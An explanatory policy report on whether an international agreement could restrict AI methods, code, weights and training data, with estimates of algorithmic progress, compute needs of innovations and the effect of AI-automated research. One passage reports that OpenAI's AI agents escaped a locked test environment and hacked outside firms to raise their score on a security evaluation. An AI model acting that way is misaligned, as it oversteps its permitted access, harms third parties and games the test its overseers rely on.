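# Restricting AI software and training data by agreement: what can be enforced and how much delay it could bring

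## What drives AI progress, and which parts an agreement could restrict

Companies build today's leading AI systems by machine learning, in which engineers have computers adjust billions of numbers until the resulting model predicts text, writes programs or answers questions well. This takes three inputs. Compute is the computing power, which comes from specialised chips. AI software covers the methods, the code and the finished models. Training data is the material a model learns from. More or better compute, software or data tends to produce a more capable model, so governments that wanted to slow AI could try to restrict any of the three.

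Proposals for an international agreement usually begin with chips, which are expensive and specialised, and thousands of which are needed to train a leading model. The more progress comes from software and data, the less effective a limit on chips would be, and in recent years a great deal of progress has come from them.

### One training run

DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a convenient example because its training run was close in size to the limits under discussion. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that training it took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a round figure for Nvidia's widely used H100, a run of that size takes about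 2.8 million chip-hours, or two months on 2,000 chips.

Before those two months begin, the developer gathers text and computer code, filters out the junk and cuts the rest into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model starts as a set of random numbers, its weights. In the first and usually longest stage, pre-training, the model predicts each next token in the text, and after each batch the training program shifts the weights slightly towards the right answers. The compute this takes follows a simple rule of thumb:

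C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of weights, D the number of tokens, and the 6 stands for roughly six operations per weight per token. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the same order of size as R1. (Many recent designs use only some of their weights on each token, and then only those count.)

The next stage is post-training, in which developers have the model attempt problems, score the attempts and reinforce whatever worked. Much of R1's step-by-step reasoning came from this stage. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that recent gains come increasingly from such techniques and from letting a finished model use more compute on each answer.

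People use the word "software" for three different things in such a run, and an agreement would have to handle each one differently.

- Ideas and methods. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, is one. Another is the rule for dividing a compute budget between weights and tokens. A method fits in a paper or in a researcher's head, so restricting it means restricting research.
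- Code. These are the programs that carry out a method on thousands of chips at once. A second team that understands the method can write its own.
- Trained weights. They cost a fortune to produce and almost nothing to copy. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives about one terabyte for the largest models that anyone can download, which fits on a portable drive. A model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training can run on a few.

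A limit on training runs therefore does nothing about weights that already exist, and it touches methods only indirectly.

### Effective compute

A better method, or better data, lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Put the other way round, the same chips do the work of a larger number. Researchers express this as

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

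with efficiency set at 1 for the methods of some starting year. The name is a little misleading, since "algorithmic" efficiency in most of these measurements includes gains from better data.

According to Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the physical compute used in large training runs grew about a million-fold between 2014 and 2023. They extrapolate that better pre-training methods contributed another factor of 22,000 over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. They note that they did not directly observe a 22,000-fold gain anywhere in their data.

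The formula also shows what happens to a limit on chips alone. This example assumes a cap of 10^24 FLOP per run and, for round numbers, a tenfold rise in efficiency each year. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let owners keep up to 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored buildings. The third column therefore gives the time a cluster of that size would need, at the same speed per chip as above.

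| Years after the cap | Compute for a model that first took 10^24 FLOP | Time on 16 H100s | A run at the cap is worth, in first-year methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | 5 years | 10^24 FLOP |
| 1 | 10^23 FLOP | 6 months | 10^25 FLOP |
| 2 | 10^22 FLOP | 18 days | 10^26 FLOP |

A hundredfold gain in training efficiency defeats the cap in two ways. Legal training runs become a hundred times more powerful, and clusters too small to be inspected can reproduce what once needed a data centre. To keep the cap effective, the parties would have to lower it as fast as efficiency rises and inspect ever smaller machines. The timing depends heavily on the assumed rate of improvement. A hundredfold gain takes a little over four years if efficiency rises threefold a year, and about thirteen months if it rises sixtyfold.

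### How fast efficiency has risen

Those two rates are the ends of the range Barnett draws from the literature. Much of the gap between them comes from researchers measuring different things.

The threefold figure comes from Ho and colleagues, who fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months. The figure is now mostly of historical interest, and it leaves out post-training, which has driven much of the progress since 2023.

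The sixtyfold figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), which estimates how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls after somebody first reaches it. Scher sorted models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on a combined index of ten benchmarks and traced the smallest training run that had reached each level. The average of the slopes was a nearly 60-fold reduction a year, and the median was 16-fold. For example, one model from the Chinese Qwen family outperformed another released seven and a half months earlier, with a tenth of the training compute.

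These slopes are noisy, ranging from about 2-fold a year at one capability level to 30,000-fold at another. A commenter objected that a method with such a spread cannot be reliable, and blamed two models that had used compute wastefully. Scher reran the analysis without them and got an average of 44-fold and a median of still 16-fold. The commenter then withdrew the point about those models, but not the general doubt about the method. Scher's best guess is 20-fold.

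Catching up takes less compute than leading because a follower can train on the outputs of a stronger model, a technique called distillation. Estimates of the follower's compute usually leave out the compute that went into the stronger model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capability of the model it copied with 3% of the training compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach a level of capability that already exists, but it does not by itself take a developer past that level.

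New capability is harder to measure, because it means estimating how much the best model would improve in a year if compute stayed constant. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places many models on one capability scale and estimates that better methods alone add about 0.297 units a year at the frontier. Capability also rises by 0.168 units each time compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), so getting the same yearly gain from compute instead would take roughly 6 times as much, or exp(0.297/0.168). Among the most efficient models, the estimate is 9 times. The paper tries to exclude distilled models, but developers seldom disclose which models are distilled, and the 0.168 figure is based on only a dozen models from Meta's Llama series.

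In February 2026 Anson Ho, who worked on both Ho papers, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in *The least understood driver of AI progress* and estimated a gain of about 10-fold a year for all training compute, including post-training. Ho called the evidence "pretty shoddy" and suspected that most of the gain comes from better data. At that rate, the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would have brought about a million-fold gain, and the differences between their designs do not seem large enough to explain it.

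Two other estimates are lower. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) finds 1.6-fold a year, but it holds the amount of data and the size of the model fixed, which excludes much of what the other estimates count. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four estimates into about 2.5-fold, but it mainly concerns the compute needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance. How fast that compute falls determines how many AI workers a given stock of chips can support, but is a weaker guide to how small a training run can get.

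| Estimate | Quantity | Rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training compute for fixed accuracy, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Gain at the frontier, converted into compute | 6× | 2–50× |
| Epoch AI | All training compute, a judgement from the literature | 10× | 2–50× |
| Scher | Training compute to match an existing model | 20× | 2–200× |
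| Tadepalli | Mainly compute to run a model at fixed performance | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× |

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. They traced most of the efficiency gain from 2017 to 2023 to the move to the transformer and a better balance between weights and training tokens, both of which help more in larger training runs. The transformer's advantage over the older design was 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds generally, a cap on compute also slows the growth of efficiency, and the first table above is too pessimistic. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the conclusions extrapolate to 10^23, which is 100,000 times as much compute. The experiments also did not test gains from data, which may not require large runs.

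The catch-up rate is the right one for estimating how soon a small or hidden project could match existing models. A rate nearer 6- to 10-fold is the better guess for how fast the best permitted model would improve under a fixed cap. Both rates come from years when anyone could publish and compute budgets were growing about fourfold annually, and nobody has measured the rate under restrictions.

### The proposals on the table

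Scher and colleagues' November 2025 draft agreement is the most explicit attempt to address both halves of the formula. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as does Barnett, and they want to prevent superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until it can be built safely, possibly for decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 used. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would need neither. People could keep using existing models.

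The draft also restricts research, though the restriction is meant to be narrow. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but give three reasons for it. First, ordinary improvement would force the thresholds down every year. Second, a single invention can force them down suddenly; the transformer alone improved efficiency about 7-fold, equal to two years of progress. Third, a quite different approach to AI might need far less compute. Their argument used the old rate of threefold improvement a year, but Scher's own estimate a month later was much higher. The higher rate strengthens the case for restricting research and also makes it more damaging if some research evades the restriction.

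Plan A asks for less and lets AI development continue at a pace the American and Chinese governments can supervise. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in 2026 as a scenario, *AI 2040*, and calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 through a joint regulatory regime. *Introducing Plan A*, a commentary by a contributor, calls this regime the linchpin because neither country slows down unless the other does. *Total research transparency would be nice*, another commentary, describes it as essentially an arms control deal that gives both sides time to gain confidence in the safety of their systems.

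In July 2026, AI companies and their employees took up the idea of slowing development. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside firms to score higher on a security evaluation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A week after the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary, but did not ask for a slowdown now (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open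 Letter*). OpenAI has separately called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when needed (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*).

"Pacing" can mean banning an activity, limiting how much of it is allowed, or delaying it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written in the week after the letter, gives an example of each. The ban is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, during which companies might have to spend all their compute on serving customers. The limit reserves perhaps 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish, leaving about 5% for making models more capable. The delay would let companies use a model to help with AI research only once about nine months had passed since it finished training.

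Even the pause leaves some software and data work unrestricted. The AI Futures Project expects that engineers would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply, and that companies might generate training data in advance and store it for use after the pause ends. In practice, a ban with these gaps works as a delay, and its length depends on what developers can still do without large training runs.

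## Why software and data are harder to control than chips

Chips are physical objects that companies have to manufacture, ship, power and cool, and a government can step in at any of those points. Software and data are information, which people can copy, send abroad or remember.

### Four properties

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists four properties that make compute governable. It is detectable because a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling, so it needs a large building and a large power supply. It is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. Finally, few firms make it. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces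 most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

The paper rates the other ingredients of AI the same way. Methods and code share a row here because the paper treats both as "algorithms".

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Few suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | High | High | High | High |
| Methods and code | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
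| Trained weights | Low | Medium | Low | High |
| Training data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

Chips are easy to detect only in large numbers. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. These estimates are judgements rather than measurements. Finding a data centre does not reveal which models run in it.

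Software and data are still much harder to control. Methods and code take up almost no room, give off no heat and need no power line. Weights and datasets take up more room, but a drive that holds them looks like any other drive. Owners can withhold all of these only while they keep them secret, so they lose that power once they publish. Software and data are also hard to count. An inspector with access to a dataset or model can count its tokens or weights, but not the copies that nobody has shown them. Methods have no natural unit, since one new idea may be worth more than a hundred others.

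The only high rating below the top row is for the supply of trained models. Few companies can produce a leading model, largely because few have enough chips. That helps a government control who makes one, but it does not help with people who already have a copy.

### What a copy costs

Only one company can use a chip at a time. But copying a method, program, model or dataset leaves the original in place, so the victim of a theft may not notice.

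The information to be controlled can also be very short. The core of GRPO, the post-training method behind R1's reasoning, fits in one sentence: the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and training reinforces those that score above the average. A competitor who learned this would know what to write, but would still have to write the code and make it run well.

Weights are much bulkier, but even a leading open model's terabyte of weights takes only a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. A dataset of 10 trillion tokens, at roughly four bytes of text per token, is about 40 terabytes, which fits in a small box of hard drives.

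Nobody can recall a copy either. Once people have downloaded a paper, they can keep sharing it at almost no cost, even if the original website takes it down. Societies try to limit such sharing with intellectual property law, contracts and criminal penalties, but Sastry and colleagues consider these far from perfectly effective, especially across borders. In the 1970s, for example, the US government failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. Sastry and colleagues also worry that such rules would hold back law-abiding developers while foreign or criminal ones carried on.

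Timing therefore matters more for software than for chips. A government can confiscate a chip years after its sale, but it has to act on software before publication or theft because copies may be impossible to recover afterward.

Some forms of control could still work after software leaks. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that as long as larger training runs keep producing better models, the most capable ones will probably come from a few developers with a great many chips, whom governments can watch. This is a good argument for controlling the leaders, but it is much weaker if the aim is to keep everybody below a fixed level of capability, because reaching that level gets cheaper every year. Some specialised models never needed much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10^23 FLOP, about a hundredth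 of what GPT-4 used and well under the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement.

### Why nobody can prove deletion

Suppose a country agrees to destroy an AI model that its rivals consider too dangerous. Inspectors could not confirm that every copy was gone, because copies of a model have no serial numbers and no manufacturer has a record of how many exist. With a stock of chips, inspectors could check the serial numbers against the manufacturer's records and watch the chips being shredded.

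Barnett says that verifying the deletion of a model's weights is an unsolved problem. Ordinary training puts many copies of the weights on different chips, and developers save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the unfinished model, throughout the run. Inspectors who watch a company wipe every known drive therefore can't tell whether copies remain elsewhere.

Tamper-proof logs kept from the first day of training would narrow the gap, but they might not record a side-channel attack, in which someone reconstructs the weights from physical traces such as a chip's power use. Such an attack would be hard for outsiders but much easier for the developer, which has the hardware in its own building and is the party the inspectors are checking.

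Even a government that had deleted every copy of a model could not prove it, so its rivals would have a reason to keep models of their own. Barnett concludes that a dangerous model would require continued surveillance of its developer and monitoring of what people run on their chips, and that even these measures could come too late if somebody had already taken the weights. A few chips are enough to run a model, so inspectors would have to look for clusters far smaller than those used to train it.

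Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop before anyone trains such a model. Their draft leaves today's models in use, so the parties do not have to prove that they have deleted them. Training data poses the same difficulty as weights, and no procedure can make people forget a method they know.

### Where control still works

A restriction on software could still achieve something, because inventing new methods and making them work at full scale takes people with rare skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier research. They based part of this estimate on the contributor lists that six developers, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, published with their models. The lists contain 2,708 names in total. Scher and colleagues raise this to about 5,000 researchers at the top companies to account for companies that don't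 publish a list.

The number of people who matter may be much smaller. David Luan, the head of Amazon's AGI research lab, said in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a very large compute budget to develop a frontier model. Looser definitions give far larger numbers. The top AI conferences draw about 70,000 people, and millions have some basic technical knowledge of AI. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, published on the website of the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests hundreds or low thousands. It drew on advice from the same institute's technical governance team, so it is not much of an independent check.

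Much of what these people know is not in any paper. Published methods tend to leave out the failed attempts, the settings that keep a run stable on thousands of chips, and the signs that a run is about to go wrong. The evidence of this know-how's value is indirect. High salaries are one sign. Another comes from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems and spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

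That shows the value of unpublished knowledge. Anthropic has presumably written some of it down in internal documents, which a thief could copy. Skill that exists only in a working team has to move with the people, which is slower and easier to notice.

The law would also deter many researchers. Scher and colleagues write that most want to be "law-abiding, gainfully employed citizens", and suggest that governments begin with the publication and funding of research. Investors would also have little reason to stay, because a company could not openly sell an illegally built model. *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges that a ban would not stop everyone, but predicts that the remaining researchers would make slower progress without funding or respectable colleagues.

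These measures work better on companies than on governments. A state can fund a secret programme and exempt it from its own laws. Barnett thinks the small number of top researchers would make it hard to recruit them secretly, but some might move to countries that refuse inspections. Scher and colleagues concede that work on a quite different approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary hardware. A free society should also limit how closely it watches its scientists. Sastry and colleagues point to privacy and freedom of association, and note that simple measures of talent, such as citation counts, are poor guides to ability.

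### When AI does the research

The case for controlling people assumes that people do the research, and this is becoming less true. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they could produce about four times as much with the best model as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

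Writing code is only part of research. In a more demanding test, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. However, humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

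AI also now supplies some of the practical know-how that papers leave out. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, Claude traced the fault to one obscure debugging setting in about two hours. The company estimates this would normally have taken two or three days.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a wider measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). The figure was under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the trend is probably more informative than the exact share.

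METR's assessment is the best outside evidence on whether all this speeds up progress. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind this estimate. Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise.

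METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. So far AI mostly helps human researchers. According to Globaia's summary, it cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. That could change soon. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the assessment as finding no clear bottleneck to further acceleration, but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

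The forecasters at the AI Futures Project changed their minds because of METR's findings. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive forecast. They now expect that sometime in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones.

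As AI makes researchers more productive, a covert project would need fewer people. The paper on DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1, lists 199 authors. If AI made each of them four times as productive, about 50 could do the same work, and a government could recruit 50 people more quietly than 200. Humans are still better than AI at choosing which problems to work on and which results to trust, but if AI catches up, a government will need to recruit almost no one.

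Barnett expects restrictions aimed at human researchers to become far less effective once AI can automate their work. An AI system that does research is a set of weights, so anyone with a copy can start more instances. These systems have no careers to lose, and inspectors cannot track where they work through employment records.

AI systems that do research need chips, both to run on and for their experiments. Anthropic observes that running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still uses compute. If these systems did the research, enforcement would again depend on controlling chips, and a hidden project's chances would depend on how much computing power the research needs.

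## How much computing power AI research needs

A researcher can think of a new method without using any chips, but somebody has to test it before a company risks a full training run on it. If early tests succeed, later ones use more computing power, and outsiders become more likely to notice them.

### From idea to full training run

Developers used to store each number in a model with 16 or 32 bits during training. Using 8 bits saves memory and lets the same chips do more operations per second, but the rounding errors can ruin a training run. The British chip company Graphcore tested 8-bit formats in 2022, Microsoft researchers tried them on larger language models in 2023, and DeepSeek used a version of the method to train DeepSeek-V3 in 2024.

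The estimates of the compute used in the two tests come from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), and the chip-hours for the full run come from *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025). The third column assumes the same speed per chip as the earlier examples.

| Stage | Compute | On H100s or similar chips | Could an outsider notice? |
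|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Almost none | None | Only through people or documents |
| Small test | 5.5 × 10^21 FLOP | 8 chips for 20 days | Almost certainly not |
| Large test | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 100 chips for a month | Probably not |
| Full training run | 2.8 million chip-hours | 2,000 chips for two months | Perhaps |

Eight H100 GPUs draw about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric shower. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) calls clusters of this size "effectively undetectable" and knows of no method that could reliably find them all.

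Even the large test could go undetected. Barnett estimates that Microsoft's hardware is equivalent to about 16 H100s, which is the limit for unmonitored chips in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement. A project could repeat the test on that many chips in about half a year.

The full training run is much harder to hide, though by Scher and colleagues' estimates DeepSeek's 2,000 chips are still a borderline case. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million chip-hours to train, eleven times as many as DeepSeek-V3, and would have been easier to detect.

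A developer could skip the large test, but that would be risky. Scher cites an interview with Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two senior Google researchers, as evidence that many ideas do well in small experiments and then disappoint in larger ones.

### What 36 innovations needed

The 8-bit tests are part of a larger catalogue. Barnett went through the published descriptions of two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and of the models they were based on. From these, Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations that the developers had used, from the transformer to a way of removing duplicate lines of text. For each one, Barnett read the original paper, added up the compute for every model trained for it, and noted the hardware used.

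Half of the innovations took less than 10^21 FLOP, about what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. The transformer took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 could perform in a little over a day. Barnett identified the hardware used for 23 of the innovations, and 13 or 14 of those needed no more than the equivalent of 8 H100s. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow the invention of new methods dramatically.

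However, a limit on operations and a limit on chips would block different innovations. By a count from Barnett's table, at most 12 of the 36 innovations would be allowed under both. Nine took almost no FLOP, mostly because they are faster ways of doing the same calculation, which researchers can check without training a whole model. But several of these nine need many chips at once, including a method of splitting a model across chips that used the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

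Most of the innovations that pass are also old. All eight from 2024 took at least 10^21 FLOP. Among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount of compute, the compute per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s, and limits on experiments would have more effect. But researchers may have used more compute because they had more. Barnett expects that under a tight limit they would run smaller experiments and stop failing ones sooner.

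The catalogue also leaves out a lot of compute, including the compute used for most failed experiments and for the large-scale checks that other teams often do later. Barnett could not include the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and did not study post-training.

These figures suggest that a limit on experiments would be hard to enforce. Eight H100s reach 10^21 FLOP in less than four days, so inspectors would have to count operations on every small machine. If the agreement limited only the number of chips, researchers could run fewer chips for longer. In a year, 16 H100s can do about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is more than the reported total for 35 of the 36 innovations. Some of the 35 would still need more chips at once, but nearly all of those are ways of spreading a large run over many chips, which are of little use to a project with only 16.

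The draft agreement's compute thresholds would not close this gap either, because they apply to single training runs. A research project can consist of dozens of runs, each below the 10^22 FLOP at which monitoring begins. Barnett therefore wants to combine compute limits with legal restrictions.

### Methods that help more at larger scale

Barnett's catalogue does not show how much each innovation contributed. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to measure this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that most of the improvements they tested were small.

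Researchers started with a small modern transformer, changed one component at a time back to an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most components saved less than half the compute. All the changes together, including the move to the transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain in efficiency, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Adding published estimates for other innovations still left the total below 100-fold, far less than the 22,000-fold gain Ho and colleagues had estimated.

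Most of the remaining gain comes from the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. Before it, many language models used a design called the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and squeezes everything so far into a memory of fixed size. A transformer can look back at each earlier token directly. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained both designs at many sizes, up to 20 or 30 million weights, and found that their errors followed the same kind of curve:

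error − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

C is the training compute, A is a constant for each design, and 1.9 is the error that would remain even in a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α sets how fast the rest of the error shrinks as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's advantage grows with compute, nearly doubling for every tenfold increase. By the paper's estimate, the advantage is 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017 and 352-fold at those of 2023.

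The other large gain came from a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. A rule that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 made models too large for the amount of text they learned from. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper corrected it in 2022, and by 2023 the correction gave another 3.7-fold gain in efficiency. The revised estimate is that efficiency rose 3,360-fold in all, or nearly 12 doublings, and these two changes account for more than 10 of them.

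That total is very uncertain because it relies on a long extrapolation. If the gap between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. The LSTM might also have done better with more tuning, since engineers have spent years learning to scale transformers.

If the pattern holds, developers under a limit on training compute would gain less from existing methods and might overlook new ones that look unimpressive in small runs. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, concludes in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* that a research ban is less necessary while training runs stay small. It also argues that a ban works less well if runs keep growing, as they would under Plan A, because the best methods become too obvious to miss. For example, even a badly built transformer would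 easily beat an LSTM at today's scale. Forethought thinks the most important post-training methods probably also help more at larger scale, but has found no conclusive evidence.

### How well small tests predict large gains

Small tests can sometimes identify a method that helps more at larger scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained models of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew as models got larger. This took three days on eight V100s, an older type of Nvidia chip, and a hidden project could do the same.

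Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and that more research could plausibly improve such predictions. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's coding performance from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. But this is easier than predicting whether a new method will beat an old one, because OpenAI was scaling up a method it had already chosen.

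Small tests can also mislead. The 2020 rule for dividing compute between model size and training data was wrong partly because it was based on models that were too small. The mistake wasted little compute within the range tested, and wasted a lot only in larger runs. The experiments behind the Chinchilla correction took about 10^23 FLOP, a hundred times the compute used to train GPT-2.

Josephson, who manages research at a University of Chicago laboratory, goes further and argues that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop. The transformer is a clear counterexample. The team's own experiments don't settle the question either. They measured training efficiency, but the only method of this kind that they tested mainly saves memory when people use the finished model. Josephson's stronger point is that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of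 H100s, far more than an independent researcher has.

A project with a few dozen chips could therefore probably find promising methods and make a reasonable guess at how well they work. It would be wrong more often than a company that can run large tests, and it would discover some of its mistakes only during the full training run.

### Whether compute or people limit research

A hidden project's chances also depend on whether more researchers, human or AI, can make up for missing chips. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute and companies respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2.

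If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input largely determines the pace of research. At zero, the inputs must be used in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers, where extra drivers are no use without more taxis.

The next table shows what this means for an agreement. It uses the standard formula

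R = (½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity

R is research effort, K is compute for experiments and L is labour, each set to 1 at today's level. The equal weights are an assumption, so the results are illustrations rather than forecasts.

| Elasticity | A tenth of the labour, same compute | 100 times the labour, same compute | 100 times the labour, a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
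| 2.58 | 0.46 | 35 | 33 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.24 | 3.7 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |

The first column of results shows roughly what a research ban might do while humans still do most of the work. Scher informally guesses that making frontier research a crime would cut the effort going into it to 1–10% of its earlier level. If the elasticity is high, violators with plenty of chips could keep nearly half of today's research effort with a tenth of the people. The ban would work much better if the elasticity is low.

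The last column describes a country that has lost most of its chips but has AI systems doing the work of a hundred times as many researchers. With a high elasticity, its research would still speed up greatly, so an agreement would have to restrict research, including research by AI systems, as well as chips. With an elasticity of 0.7 or lower, the limit on compute alone would keep research below today's pace, and a ban on research would add less.

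In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily compute and labour can replace each other in AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and compared changes in compute per employee with changes in wages and the price of compute. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes.

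They then assumed that researchers need a certain number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs, whatever those cost. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. Compute had become cheaper, but training runs had grown so fast that each of these large experiments had become more expensive relative to wages. Whether compute limits research therefore depends largely on whether small experiments are good enough.

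The data are too weak to choose between the two answers. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for OpenAI's split of compute between research and training, a ratio of one to three in 2024, and applied it to all four companies in every year. This weakens the second estimate most, because it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), who include Whitfill and Wu, cite a very different estimate for the same company and year in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, with 90% of research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. They call Whitfill and Wu's earlier findings inconclusive.

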